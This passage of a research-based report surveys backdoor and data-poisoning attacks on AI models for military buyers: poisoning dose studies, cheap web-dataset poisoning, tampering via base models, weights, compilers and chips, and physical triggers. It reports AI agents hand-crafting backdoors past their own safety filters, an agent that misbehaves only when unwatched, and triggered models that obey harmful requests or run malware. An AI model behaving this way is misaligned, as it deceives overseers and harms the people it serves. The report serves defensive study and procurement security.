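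The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as noticeable damage, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

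In two further experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share. In the first, an existing model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In the second, a chat model learned through fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

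This study has considerable limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and of little use to most attackers, though it could disable a commander's planning assistant during an operation. Anthropic says in its account of the work that earlier research had found harmful behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, harder to implant than gibberish. The largest model was small by current standards. The team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product, and it found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

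Experiments in 2026 support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but also show that the number needed depends heavily on the task. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise an existing model. For one classifier, 23 poisoned examples raised the attack success rate above 90 percent, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.5 and 96.8 percent at every poisoning level tested.

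*SilentCall* (2026) concerns AI agents that make a hidden call to a software tool when they meet a trigger. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49 percent of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. However, if poisoned examples outnumber ordinary ones, the model starts to misbehave without the trigger, and a tester can catch it easily.

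Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a trigger could cause a much more dangerous behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's program. They poisoned the pretraining data of three models, then trained each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt ran the program. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of requests for the largest agent, which had 4 billion weights, 51.9 percent for the middle one and 13.1 percent for the smallest, so the larger models were more vulnerable to the same proportion of poison. None lost measurable ability on ordinary work, and the later training, all of it on clean data, did not remove the backdoor.

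The trigger in those runs was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's computers. With a rare string of characters as the trigger instead, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5 percent. The number of poisoned documents was also large, at about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the rate was 1.4 percent in a single training run.

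The table puts these results side by side. The experiments measured success in different ways, so the last column does not rank them.

| Experiment | What the attacker wanted | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Wrong answer from a small classifier | 23 | Above 90% success |
| Turner and colleagues, repeating *BadNets* | Wrong answer from an image classifier | 75 | Backdoor implanted |
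| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at all four model sizes |
| *SilentCall* | Hidden use of a tool | About 1,000 | At least 90% success in many runs |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | Running a malicious program | 2,500 | 1.4% of requests |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | Running a malicious program | About 500,000 | 10.5% of requests |
| Hu and colleagues, file path | Running a malicious program | About 500,000 | 92.7% of requests |

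The figure of 250 documents is not a safety threshold. A small classifier could contain a backdoor even if the contractor shows that fewer than 250 suspicious documents entered its training set, and an attacker who places 250 documents will not necessarily gain control of an agent.

### Access to public datasets

Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set, not producing enough of them, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this step in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found that it could be cheap.

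Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and distributing the pictures would be expensive or would raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads their own copies of the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domain names expire, and anyone can then buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. The captions stay the same, so an attacker can give a new picture a wrong label without changing the list.

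Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular image collections. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of its sites had already lapsed. To find out whether people still downloaded such collections, the researchers bought lapsed sites listed in ten of them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but supplied no pictures.

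"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports a test on a copy of LAION-400M, using captions whose pictures an attacker could have replaced for $1,000. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the collection, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60 percent of trials. The attack targeted one particular image and had no trigger, so it shows that a very small amount of poisoned data can change a model's behavior but does not demonstrate a backdoor.

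Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic copies of it made on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but an edit made just before copying stays in the copy permanently. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text this way. That would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used training collection, which is more than the share Hu and colleagues needed.

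*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) extended research on data poisoning to public discussion pages, where anyone can post text on sites they don't own. Many earlier studies ignored the filtering that developers apply to text collected from the web. The researchers built a method for estimating how much planted text survives collection and filtering, and concluded that poisoning training data through these pages is feasible.

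Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks of the kind they had described and found none. In one collection, only one site had a new owner and different pictures, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the ten collections adopted hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed.

### Military training data

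Armed forces now rely on AI for decisions that an enemy would want to influence. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) cite the US military's use of its Maven Smart System for targeting in the conflict with Iran, and similar systems in Russia, China and Israel. They argue that because these systems depend on large amounts of data, corrupting that data is a possible military strategy.

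Open imagery is the easiest training source for an outsider to tamper with. A contractor may start from a base model trained on web pictures and then add public photographs of foreign equipment. For a common truck, a few dozen planted photographs would be a small share of many thousands, although the experiments on dose suggest that this dilution offers less protection than the contractor might hope. For a rarely seen missile launcher, only a few hundred photographs may exist. The contractor will want all of them, and an enemy that owns the launcher is well placed to supply planted ones.

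Purchased data come with labels that the buyer can check, but a small number of false labels is easy to miss. If 75 of 50,000 images have false labels, as in the experiment by Turner and colleagues, a random check of 300 images has only a 36 percent chance of including one, and a 95 percent chance requires checking about 2,000. Turner and colleagues first ranked the images with a trusted classifier, which is much more efficient but requires some data that the seller did not provide. Neither method detects poisoned images that have correct labels.

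Labelling subcontractors have access to every example. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* shows that an attacker can implant a backdoor by changing labels alone. At ten seconds a photograph, one person could assign 75 false labels in under 15 minutes. Souly and colleagues mention that an adversary could infiltrate the outside contractors who produce fine-tuning data, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web.

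A labeller who cannot alter the photographs has to use a trigger that already occurs in them. If the trigger occurs in 75 of 50,000 training photographs, it should occur in four or five photographs in a random test of 3,000. The buyer may notice it there, unless the same subcontractor also labelled the test photographs.

Data collected in the field can be poisoned even if every contractor is honest. Network traffic is the clearest case, because the enemy generates part of it. Reese and colleagues describe an intrusion detector that learns from poisoned training data to ignore any traffic containing a hidden trigger. Malware collected to train a classifier carries a similar risk, because attackers made the files. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) cites an experiment that put backdoors into malware classifiers by poisoning about 2 percent of the samples,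 all with correct labels.

Aerial photographs are harder to poison from the ground. An enemy can paint a symbol on his trucks and let drones photograph them, but honest labellers will still label them "truck", and Turner and colleagues found that adding a trigger to ordinary, correctly labelled images seldom works. Their successful attacks altered the pixels in image files, which an enemy cannot do by painting a truck. He would do better to deceive the labellers. If he disguises tanks as trucks, always under the same unusual netting, and the labellers believe the disguise, they will label the tanks "truck". This is a conjecture from the laboratory results, and it would take many disguised tanks to reach even the small amounts of poisoned data reported there.

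Many of these experiments also gave the attacker advantages that he would lack against a military program. Turner and colleagues generally assumed that he knew the model's architecture and training procedure, and their attacks weakened when he knew these only approximately. Routine image preparation can also interfere with an attack. When the training images were randomly flipped and cropped, a trigger in one corner became almost useless, and the researchers had to redesign it. If a program trains on images from its own sensor, outsiders have few ways to plant a trigger except through the base model.

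Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to the defender, because the attacker has to act first and the defender can then examine both the data and the trained model. A military buyer has this advantage only if the contractor hands over the training data. With only the weights, the buyer cannot look for mislabelled photographs, count how often a patch appears or find out who supplied the pictures.

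## Implanting a trigger without touching the data

A model could contain a backdoor even if the contractor hands over every training photograph and the buyer's staff find no planted patch or false label in any of them. The contractor probably started from a base model that someone else had trained, copied the architecture from published code, stored the weights on a server, and used other companies' software and chips to run the model. Researchers have shown that an attacker could implant a backdoor at each of these points without touching the contractor's data.

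### The inherited base model

Many image classifiers have two parts. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that summarises its content, so similar pictures produce similar lists. A much smaller classifier then turns the list into a label. Training an encoder can take an enormous number of pictures, such as the 400 million captioned ones OpenAI used for its CLIP encoder. A contractor with a few thousand photographs of soldiers may therefore download an encoder that is already trained and train only the small classifier.

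In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) altered encoders so that a picture containing the trigger produced nearly the same numbers as a picture of the attacker's chosen class. They then used clean data to train classifiers that took only these numbers as input, and the classifiers inherited the backdoor. In one test on traffic signs, the attack success rate was 99 percent. Clean accuracy usually fell by no more than 1 percent, if at all. The attack also worked when the researchers altered their own copies of encoders released by Google and OpenAI.

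The contractor did nothing wrong, so an audit of its data and training would find no problems. Jia and colleagues also ran two backdoor detectors on the finished classifiers, and neither found the backdoor.

The attacker doesn't need the contractor's photographs, but he has to guess what the contractor will build and have at least one picture of the class he wants the model to choose. Neither is difficult if the customer is an army and the class is "civilian". It may be harder to get the contractor to download the attacker's copy of the encoder instead of the original.

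Language models carry a similar risk. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead AI coding agents to run malicious code.

### Direct edits to the weights

Someone who can write to the weights file can implant a backdoor without training the model. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did this by changing the weights of finished image classifiers. Across four datasets and four architectures, the attack success rate was at least 96 percent, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. They needed only a small number of images similar to the training data, not the training data itself.

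A buyer who has all the training data cannot expose such an edit just by retraining the model and comparing the weights, because two untampered training runs that start from different random weights also end with different weights.

The evidence on whether these backdoors survive further training is mixed. Hong and colleagues designed theirs to resist fine-tuning. But in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues put a handcrafted backdoor into a model for German traffic signs, and one pass of fine-tuning on Belgian signs removed it. A contractor who keeps training might therefore destroy an edit without knowing it was there. An insider could avoid this by editing the final file after training has finished.

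Editing weights by hand used to take considerable expertise. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do it for less than $30 per model in usage fees. The targets were five vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. The attack success rate was 93 to 100 percent on the three models that screen pictures for harmful content, and 78 to 100 percent on the two that read text in pictures. The triggers were too faint for a person to notice, and clean accuracy barely changed. The smallest edit changed 0.0003 percent of the weights, which would be 9,000 weights in a model with 3 billion. The agents' safety filters were a weak obstacle. They stopped one of the two agents tested from attacking one model, but the other agent completed that attack.

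In the same study, an AI agent that inspected only the weights flagged every backdoored model and none of the sound ones. The test was small, and other agents had made the backdoors. An attacker who expects such an inspection may be able to hide the edit better. Hong and colleagues doubt that a complete defence against handcrafted backdoors is possible, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it.

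### The architecture

A model's architecture is like a formula with blanks for the weights, and an attacker can also tamper with the formula. Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a component that reacts to the trigger whatever the weights are. On CIFAR-10, their best model classified 80.2 percent of clean images correctly, close to the 81.4 percent of a backdoor-free model. With the trigger present, its accuracy dropped to 10.0 percent, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The backdoor-free model scored 77.8 percent on the same images.

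They then threw away all the weights and trained the same architecture from scratch to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. With the trigger present, the new model identified everyone as Will Smith. Retraining from scratch did remove backdoors implanted through poisoned data or handcrafted weights. A government that retrains a contractor's model on its own clean data would therefore still have the backdoor if it kept the contractor's architecture.

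This attack has two weaknesses. The attacker could make the model fail but could not choose which wrong answer it gave, although any wrong answer may be enough for someone trying to hide a tank. The design also needs a direct connection from the input image to a late stage of the network, and an engineer can look for one by reading the architecture, which is much easier than reading millions of weights. However, some developers now use software to design architectures, and the results can be so irregular that an extra connection would not stand out.

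Researchers know little about how reliably inspectors would find such components in practice. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that no mainstream benchmark includes detailed annotations of them.

### The compiler

A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a malicious compiler could put a backdoor into a program whose source code was clean. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, did the same to neural networks by altering TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler. The compiled model checks each input for the trigger, replaces the answer if the trigger is present, and otherwise runs normally. The attack therefore succeeded 100 percent of the time without changing accuracy on clean inputs. The training data, weights and architecture contain no trace of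 the backdoor, because the compiler adds it later.

The triggers would also be almost impossible to find by chance. The text trigger was one of about 4.8 million possible patterns, and Clifford and colleagues did not find it in Wikipedia. A tester who already knew the text trigger's style and length could try every pattern in about 80 minutes at 1,000 prompts a second, but the image trigger was one of about 10^90 possible patterns, too many to search.

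The only remaining place to look is the compiled program. In one compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, and the whole program was several times longer than that function. Clifford and colleagues consider such a backdoor generally infeasible to find unless the inspector already knows the precise attack.

### The chip

Neural networks often run on accelerators, chips specialised for their arithmetic. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, in *Evil from Within*, hid a malicious circuit in the design of a commercial accelerator. The circuit replaced 30 of a traffic-sign model's weights as they entered the chip. The altered model classified about 78 percent of stop signs bearing the trigger as "right of way" signs. The model file never changed, so it would still pass a cryptographic check. The extra circuitry took up less than 1 percent of the design and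 did not slow the chip down.

The attacker needs enough access to tamper with the chip's design or manufacture, and later to obtain the model from a fielded device and load the replacement weights into the chip. Warnecke and colleagues argue that a state could do this, and name military systems as one likely target. They demonstrated the attack on a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture, but they expect it to work on fixed chips too.

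The delay between the two stages is a particular problem for acceptance testing. The chip runs the correct model until the attacker loads the replacement weights, so even a tester who showed it the future trigger would see the right answer. Finding the malicious circuit, which is already in the chip, could require photographing the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope and working out what an unfamiliar circuit does. Warnecke and colleagues consider this impractical for large numbers of chips, even for a state.

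The table shows how a clean result from one check can leave the later routes open.

| Where the attacker makes the change | A check that would miss it | Would training all the weights again from scratch remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Inspecting the contractor's own data | Yes, if the base model's weights go too |
| Final weights | Inspecting all the training data | Yes |
| Architecture | Inspecting the data and weights | No |
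| Compiler | Inspecting the data, weights and architecture | No |
| Chip | Verifying the model file | Only until the attacker loads new replacement weights |

### Triggers that work only under certain operating conditions

All the backdoors described so far respond to the input alone, but an attacker can add a second condition that depends on how the operator runs the system. In August 2026, *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues) demonstrated this with mixture-of-experts vision models. These models divide a picture into pieces and send each piece to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. A limit on how many pieces each expert can process at once keeps the work evenly spread, and any excess pieces skip that expert.

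The researchers built models in which one set of experts contained a backdoor and a later set suppressed it. When a computer processed up to 32 pictures at a time, the suppression kept the attack success rate below 9 percent. At 128 pictures, many pieces of the pictures skipped the suppressing experts, and the rate rose to between 76 and 87 percent. Clean accuracy was at most 1.3 percentage points below that of a sound model.

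This attack defeats even a tester who guesses the trigger. If he shows the model ten triggered photographs in a small batch, he will see about one error at most, which looks like an ordinary mistake. Zou and colleagues also ran four well-known backdoor defences at the small batch size, and none found the backdoor. But the attack depends on the buyer using the supplier's recommended settings, including a limit that tightens as batches grow. A reviewer can read those settings and ask why they are there. Zou and colleagues recommend testing at several batch sizes and limits, including ones that force the model to skip pieces.

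In an AI agent, the second condition can be the absence of supervision. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration called AdaptiveBackdoor, in which an agent misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was watching. One clue was a setting that let it act without the user's confirmation. An acceptance test in which an engineer approves every action would never meet that condition.

### The tested model and the fielded model

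The deployed model often differs from the one that passed the test because the contractor changes it afterwards. Drones and missiles have limited memory and power, so engineers compress the model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. They then compile it for the chip.

The difference matters even if everyone is honest. In Warnecke and colleagues' experiment, quantisation alone reduced the accuracy of the clean traffic-sign model from 97.43 to 94.49 percent, which more than doubled its errors. If a contract required 95 percent accuracy, the model would pass before quantisation and fail afterwards.

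An attacker can use quantisation to hide a backdoor from testing. Clifford and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues on backdoors that stay dormant in the full-precision model and become active only after quantisation, with an average attack success rate of 99.7 percent. The full-precision version would behave correctly even if a buyer tested it with the exact trigger. Quantisation can also weaken a backdoor. Warnecke and colleagues reached a 90 percent success rate before quantisation by changing only seven weights, but after quantisation the rate levelled off at about 83 percent however many weights they changed.

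The buyer should therefore run the acceptance test on the final compiled model, on the same type of chip and with the same settings as in the field, and repeat it after every update. This catches ordinary losses of accuracy and backdoors that respond to a known or correctly guessed trigger. It does not make a random sample any more likely to include an unknown trigger.

Comparing the fielded version with the original can reveal some tampering. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the chip's outputs with those of the same quantised model running in software. Their attack replaces 30 weights that the model also uses on ordinary pictures, so once the attacker has loaded the replacements, the exact scores should differ slightly even without the trigger. The comparison would miss a backdoor like ImpNet, which leaves the output unchanged for every input without the trigger.

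Buyers could also compile the model themselves. Clifford and colleagues urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they cannot verify, even though this may make the models less efficient. This may be difficult, because a chip may work only with its maker's software. The accelerator that Warnecke and colleagues used stores compiled models in a proprietary format, and the maker's tools could not display the weights inside, so the researchers had to work out the format themselves. Signatures and build records can show who supplied a compiled file. But *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about ImpNet, points out that a trustworthy model needs a known history for everything that went into it, including the compiler.

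### Insiders and intruders

An employee with permission to change the weights file or the build software can tamper with a model without breaking in. Reese and colleagues cite a Reuters report, based on a Chinese news source, that an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, sabotaged the training of a model by altering code without permission. Few details are public, and the report does not describe a hidden trigger. If the report is accurate, it shows that even a junior employee can damage a model at a large AI company. Reese and colleagues also cite cases involving Tesla, Google and Yahoo, in which employees were accused of stealing code or trade secrets. Someone with enough access to copy a model may also be able to alter it.

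Outsiders can sometimes gain similar access. Researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in the AI services of SAP, a business software company, and Hugging Face, a large public repository of models. The flaws let them reach other customers' private models or related files. Reese and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such flaws to modify models.

They also describe a safeguard in Apple's Private Cloud Compute service. The computing environment is short-lived, and each refresh erases any changes an insider has made. The safeguard would not help a contractor whose insider had altered the master copy, because every refresh would restore the altered version.

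### What has happened outside laboratories

Attackers have put malicious code into model files and uploaded them to public repositories. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from a backdoor in the weights. Malicious code in a file is a conventional software attack, and security tools can look for it without analyzing how the model classifies pictures.

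Attackers have also targeted the software that developers use to build models. Clifford and colleagues mention a malicious component that got into PyTorch, a machine-learning framework that developers had downloaded more than 15 million times in a month. That incident did not put triggers into models, but it shows that the route ImpNet would need is realistic.

In the PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers showed that they could trick people into downloading a tampered language model by giving it a name very similar to a genuine model's. Spammers have made real attempts to change a model's behaviour, by gradually shifting what Gmail's filter treats as spam, but neither they nor the PoisonGPT researchers used a hidden trigger.

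In January 2026, the TrojAI program reported that it had found no coordinated backdoor attack on widely deployed systems. That finding does not cover the months since, and how reassuring it is depends on how many models the program scanned and how good its detectors were. Suppose a detector catches 70 percent of backdoors and finds none in 3,000 randomly chosen models. Under the zero-failure bound, up to about 0.14 percent of all the models could still be backdoored, or about 1,400 in a repository of a million. The true number could be higher if real attackers use methods that the detector misses more often. Scans of public repositories also do not cover models that a contractor keeps private.

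The most successful attacks are the least likely to become public. Banerjee, who has written about AI sabotage for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls this survivorship bias. Victims are reluctant to admit that their systems were compromised, and attackers have no reason to publicize what they did. A victim may not even know about the attack, because a triggered failure looks like an ordinary mistake.

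The lack of known cases is better evidence about criminals than about states. A criminal who wants to get banned pictures past a filter has to use his backdoor repeatedly, and each use gives the victim another chance to notice a pattern. If such attacks were common, somebody would probably have caught one by now. A state that has put a backdoor into an enemy's targeting system has a strong reason not to use it until a war begins.

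Attackers may have avoided backdoors until recently because backdoors took skill to build and there were easier options, such as malicious code and stolen passwords. Now that backdooring a model costs $30, this is a weaker reason to expect that attackers will not bother.

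## Triggers an enemy could use in the field

Someone who puts a backdoor into a military model may have to wait years to use it, and may then get only one chance. The trigger has to be so rare that no acceptance test includes it by accident. It also has to work when it is photographed at an angle, in rain or at dusk, and after software has compressed the picture. The attacker must be able to show it to the model when he wants the model to fail. These requirements conflict. A faint pattern of pixels almost never occurs naturally, but it disappears when the picture is blurred. Sunglasses are still visible in a blurred picture, but they appear in many ordinary photographs.

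### Added patterns and real objects

Most laboratory triggers are small patterns that researchers add to an image file. Wenger et al. (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* that an attacker using such a trigger must be able to edit images while the system is running. An enemy with that much access to a targeting system would have simpler ways to sabotage it.

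Printing the pattern and holding it up to the camera is less reliable. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Li, Zhai and colleagues found that the usual backdoors work far less well when the trigger's position or appearance differs from training. Later researchers tried to train models to handle such differences. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), for example, varies the trigger's size during training to imitate changes in distance.

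Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven physical triggers, including sunglasses, a bandana, white tape and clip-on earrings, and trained three face-recognition models on the pictures. Six of the triggers made the models give the attacker's answer 94 to 100 percent of the time, except for white tape on one model, where the rate was 81 percent. The earrings worked 58 to 85 percent of the time, but they also reduced accuracy on photos without the trigger, to as low as 63 percent, so a buyer would have rejected at least one of those models.

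These figures overstate how well the attack would work in the field. A quarter of the training data was poisoned, hundreds of times the share that some digital attacks need, and the test photographs showed the same ten people as the training photographs. Sunglasses would also be a poor trigger against a buyer who tests outdoors.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, came closer to a military use. They attacked object detectors, which draw a box around each person or vehicle they find in a picture, and tried to make them miss a person. The trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which cost about $3.50 online. They added about 500 pictures to the training data, roughly 3 percent of the total, and drew boxes around everyone in them except the person in the blue shirt.

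People wearing the same shirt in other colours did get boxes, so the detector learned to respond only to the bear on a blue shirt. A combination can be rare even if its parts are not. If one person in 20 wears a blue T-shirt and one in 5,000 wears this bear, and the two are unrelated, only one in 100,000 wears both.

The team then filmed 19 short videos, totalling about 11,800 frames, at distances of up to 10 metres. Across three types of detector, the attack success rate averaged between 90 and 100 percent in every setting, including a dim car-park entrance and a crowded basketball court. The rate was lowest indoors, where the light was poor. The detectors' average score on ordinary pictures fell by no more than 0.05 percentage points.

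The attack also had clear limits:

- When the wearer turned his back and hid the bear, the detectors found him.
- A success included any frame in which the box was badly misplaced, and a misplaced box could still alert an operator.
- A fourth detector, Faster R-CNN, mostly resisted poisoned data, with success rates usually below 5 percent. The researchers had to change its training procedure as well, which a corrupt contractor could do but a stranger who tampers with a public dataset could not.
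- When the researchers put the backdoor into a base model and then fine-tuned it, the success rate averaged 78 percent.

Physical triggers are also hard to time. *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on fluorescent-ink triggers for traffic signs, notes that an object left in place affects every system that passes, and that somebody has to come back to remove it. An attacker can switch on a laser dot from a distance, but people can see it and trace it to its source. A patch on a uniform is easier to control, because soldiers can put it on when they need it.

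Researchers have also tried triggers that require no added object. One is the angle at which an object is turned, though *CIS-BA* (2025) notes that few kinds of object can take such angles in the real world. Another is a particular combination of objects in the same scene.

### Aerial pictures and radar

A trigger on a T-shirt may be visible to a gate camera 10 metres away, but a surveillance aircraft is much farther away. Published backdoors for aerial and satellite pictures mostly avoid the problem of distance by editing the image files. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes one that filters the fine detail out of the trigger before blending it into the picture, so that a person cannot see it. An enemy on the ground has no obvious way to reproduce that edit.

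The most useful field test concerns adversarial examples, not backdoors. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the US research organisation RAND Corporation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues designed colourful patches to stop three detection models from finding a Jeep. They then drove the Jeep through high desert while a drone filmed it from as high as 400 feet. When they added the patches to pictures digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. Printed patches interfered with detection at lower altitudes but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

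The same limit applies to a backdoor, since a trigger does nothing if the sensor cannot resolve it. But the designer of an adversarial patch has to use whatever pattern fools the model, and that pattern may depend on fine detail. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the pattern and trains the model to respond to it, so he can pick a coarser one. How much altitude this would gain him is unknown, because Ma and colleagues stopped at 10 metres and the RAND team did not test backdoors.

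Synthetic aperture radar builds images from radar echoes and works at night. Zeng, Wei and colleagues, in *CMo-IABA* (July 2026), describe their attack as the first backdoor attack on models that classify these images. They tested it on images of military vehicles and ships, using six types of model, and report that it outperformed five existing attacks. The trigger is a scattering of noisy pixels that a search program chose to be effective and hard to see. The trigger exists only in the image file, so the experiment shows that a radar model can learn a backdoor, but not that an enemy could activate it from the ground.

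Physical attacks on these systems have only been simulated. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports that nobody had physically demonstrated any attack on radar target recognition, and that methods designed for cameras do not work on radar because the sensors work differently. In RAND's simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a detection model's score from 57 to 32 percent. After the team retrained the model on images that included reflectors, it scored 56 percent. A defender who knows about a physical trick can therefore sometimes undo its effect quickly.

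### Image styles and everyday objects

A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, makes it possible to compare three kinds of trigger inside one model. The organisers put 16 backdoors into an image classifier and asked contestants to reconstruct the triggers in a form people could recognise. Reese and colleagues reproduce the success rates.

| Kind of trigger | Examples | Backdoors | Attack success rate |
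|---|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the picture | Smiley emoji, green star | 4 | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | Jaguar, wood grain | 4 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature of the scene | Fork, chair, potted plant | 8 | 17.6–42.8% |

The patches averaged about 95 percent, the styles about 94 percent, and the natural features only 33 percent. This is probably because an added patch looks much the same every time, while forks vary in shape and angle and may be partly covered by a napkin. The model had to learn the whole category from the poisoned pictures.

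Some real objects do work well as triggers. The blue T-shirt worked nearly every time at close range. Ma and colleagues trained their detectors to respond to one particular shirt, while the SaTML model had to respond to forks in general. The experiments differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that an attacker would do better with a specific, mass-produced item than with a category. A specific item is also less likely to appear in the buyer's test.

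Style triggers work well in the laboratory but are awkward to use in the field. An attacker who cannot edit the picture would have to change the light, the weather or the sensor. A model could learn to fail in heavy fog, but the attacker would have to wait for fog, and the buyer's testers might have to wait for it too. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* also lists an attack on object detectors that uses temperature as the trigger.

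### When a low success rate is enough

According to Reese and colleagues, a trigger that works a third of the time may still be useful if the model receives it many times or if many people use the model.

If each truck has a 33 percent chance of getting past an automated checkpoint, a smuggler who sends ten has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the results are independent. Even the chair, the weakest SaTML trigger at 17.6 percent, would give him an 86 percent chance. Both figures are probably too high, because ten similar trucks in the same light will tend to get the same result.

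An unreliable trigger can also produce many bad answers if many people use the same model. According to Bresnick and Probasco, armed forces use AI decision support for tasks ranging from logistics to cyber operations. If 1,000 staff officers each asked the same assistant a question containing the trigger, and the trigger worked 17.6 percent of the time, about 176 of them would get bad answers. An attacker who wanted to corrupt one particular decision would still fail about five times out of six.

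An attack with a low success rate does not help someone who has to stay hidden. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if an attack hides a vehicle in 99 percent of video frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second will still detect it about once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough for tracking software to follow it. At a 33 percent success rate, the camera would detect the vehicle 20 times a second.

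This calculation assumes that one frame's result has no effect on the next, which is doubtful for a backdoor. In several of Ma and colleagues' videos, the detector did not find the wearer in any frame. If each frame had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing him, he would go undetected through an 11-second video at 60 frames a second only about once in 750 attempts. A trigger that stays in clear view may therefore hide its wearer for much longer than RAND's figure suggests, at least at short range.

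Weak backdoors may also be easier to hide because, as Reese and colleagues note, they need fewer poisoned examples.

### Triggers for control systems and language models

Some military models, called control policies, choose actions instead of labelling pictures. They take in readings such as speed, position and distance, and decide whether to turn, brake or accelerate. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and receives a reward for good results. The trigger for a backdoor in a control policy can be a situation, so a driverless truck might brake hard whenever the vehicle ahead holds a certain speed at a certain distance. Research on such backdoors is several years old, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* cites an early study of them in learned systems for controlling traffic congestion.

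If the trigger is a traffic situation, an attacker can create it by driving in a particular way, and has no strange object to explain if someone stops him. But a trigger that covers a wide range of speeds and distances will also occur in ordinary traffic during testing, and if the range is very narrow, the attacker may be unable to match it with a real vehicle on a real road.

A language model's trigger can be a single word. Reese and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion weights whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant written as one word. The model refused a request for help with robbing a bank, but agreed when the trigger was added to the end of the same request. They also studied two models whose replies became condescending when the prompt contained a trigger word, "thick" for one model and "seriously" for the other. An ordinary test could easily include those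 common words, but would almost never include the plant name. But an analyst might notice that CalatheaOrnata was out of place in an intelligence report.

Weather and viewing angle don't affect digital text, so a trigger phrase usually reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it. The attacker still has to get the phrase into something the model will read, such as an intercepted message or a web page, and it may be lost if that text is translated or summarized first.

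If the trigger is a date or a topic, the enemy doesn't have to deliver it to the model. Suppose the trigger is the name of a small island that hardly anyone mentions until a crisis begins there. The name would be rare in an acceptance test but would appear in nearly every document during the crisis. The experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that such triggers can work well, since a company's name in a file path activated their backdoor far more often than a rare string of characters did. However, the enemy gives up control over timing. A war may start before the chosen date, and a planning exercise about the island could set off the backdoor years early, in front of the people best placed to notice.

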